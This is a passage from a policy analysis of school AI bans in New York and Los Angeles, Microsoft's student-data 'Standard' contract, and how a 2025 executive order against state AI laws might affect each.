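Common Dreams reported that President Trump has joined the AI industry in pushing to stop states from passing their own regulations. In December 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. In his office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), California Governor Newsom objected that the order would hurt states that protect children and other vulnerable people.

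An executive order can't repeal a state law. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. But it told them to exempt state laws on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Public schools are part of state and local government, so a rule about which software they use fits fairly clearly within the second exemption.

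Classroom bans and product vetting are therefore relatively safe. Even without the exception, the federal government would struggle to argue that a state must let its own schools use a product. It could try to attach conditions to federal money, but that would be slower and less direct.

Laws that regulate companies are more vulnerable to being overridden by a federal law. If a state gave parents the right to sue AI companies over student data, as Golin wants, the industry would probably argue that federal law should override it. The state would reply that it was protecting children. The outcome would depend on how Congress worded the federal law, and a broad exception for child safety would protect most of what the critics want.

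The Standard is a contract that Microsoft chose to sign, so a federal law against state AI regulation would probably not affect it. Critics have overlooked this advantage. If Congress did block states from regulating AI, contracts like this one might become the main source of AI-specific protections for student data.

Federal disability law limits how far a ban can go. New York says it must provide any technology in a student's special education plan, whatever its AI policy. A school that used a ban written like Middleton's to take away a child's communication software would risk a lawsuit.

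### Do the contract and the bans compete?

The bans and the Standard mostly serve different purposes. The bans determine whether students use AI, while the Standard limits what a company may do with the data if they do. A fourth grader in New York has little need for the Standard this year because she can't use Copilot at school. Her teacher might need it, since teachers there may still use approved AI for planning, and the Standard protects both their own data and any student information they enter.

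Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, supports both for roughly this reason. He told Sparks that the Standard starts to address student privacy, which he called "a grave concern," but he still wants trained teachers to vet the materials before the moratorium ends. So in his view, a product needs good privacy terms before students use it, but those terms don't show that it is suitable for an eight-year-old.

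Mulgrew's position is consistent, though it also suits his union. Under his plan, teachers would judge the products, and many of them would presumably have trained at the industry-funded Academy. A review that included researchers with no ties to the industry would be more convincing. The city's advisory coalition is broader, with seats for parents, students and outside experts as well as the unions.

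There is little sign so far that the Standard has persuaded lawmakers they needn't act, which is what Golin fears it will do. New Jersey's bill made the news two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and California's teachers asked for a moratorium almost three months after it. Freitas cited the Microsoft agreement alongside the New York and Los Angeles restrictions and argued that every California student deserves "the same protections". His union, which belongs to the AFT, treated the agreement as a reason to ask for more.

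This is weak evidence, because the people pushing for these measures were already worried about AI. Golin's fear concerns undecided legislators, who will face the question in the 2027 sessions. He will have been right to worry if Microsoft's lobbyists tell them that a privacy bill is unnecessary because districts can already opt in. If the company instead supports putting the same terms into law, its description of the Standard as a stopgap will look sincere.

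Microsoft's stopgap argument also applies to only part of the debate. It fairly describes the limits on training and memory files, but most of the proposed bans would decide at what age students should use AI, so neither those bans nor the Standard would reduce the need for the other.

A ban and the critics' demands can also work in sequence. New York's advisory report is due in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee has scheduled its last meeting for the same month, so both districts will probably decide what to do next that spring or summer. A district could use the pause to add the protections to its contract, name Copilot Chat as a covered product and settle who handles parental consent. If it waits until students are using the software again, it will be negotiating over a product its schools already depend on.
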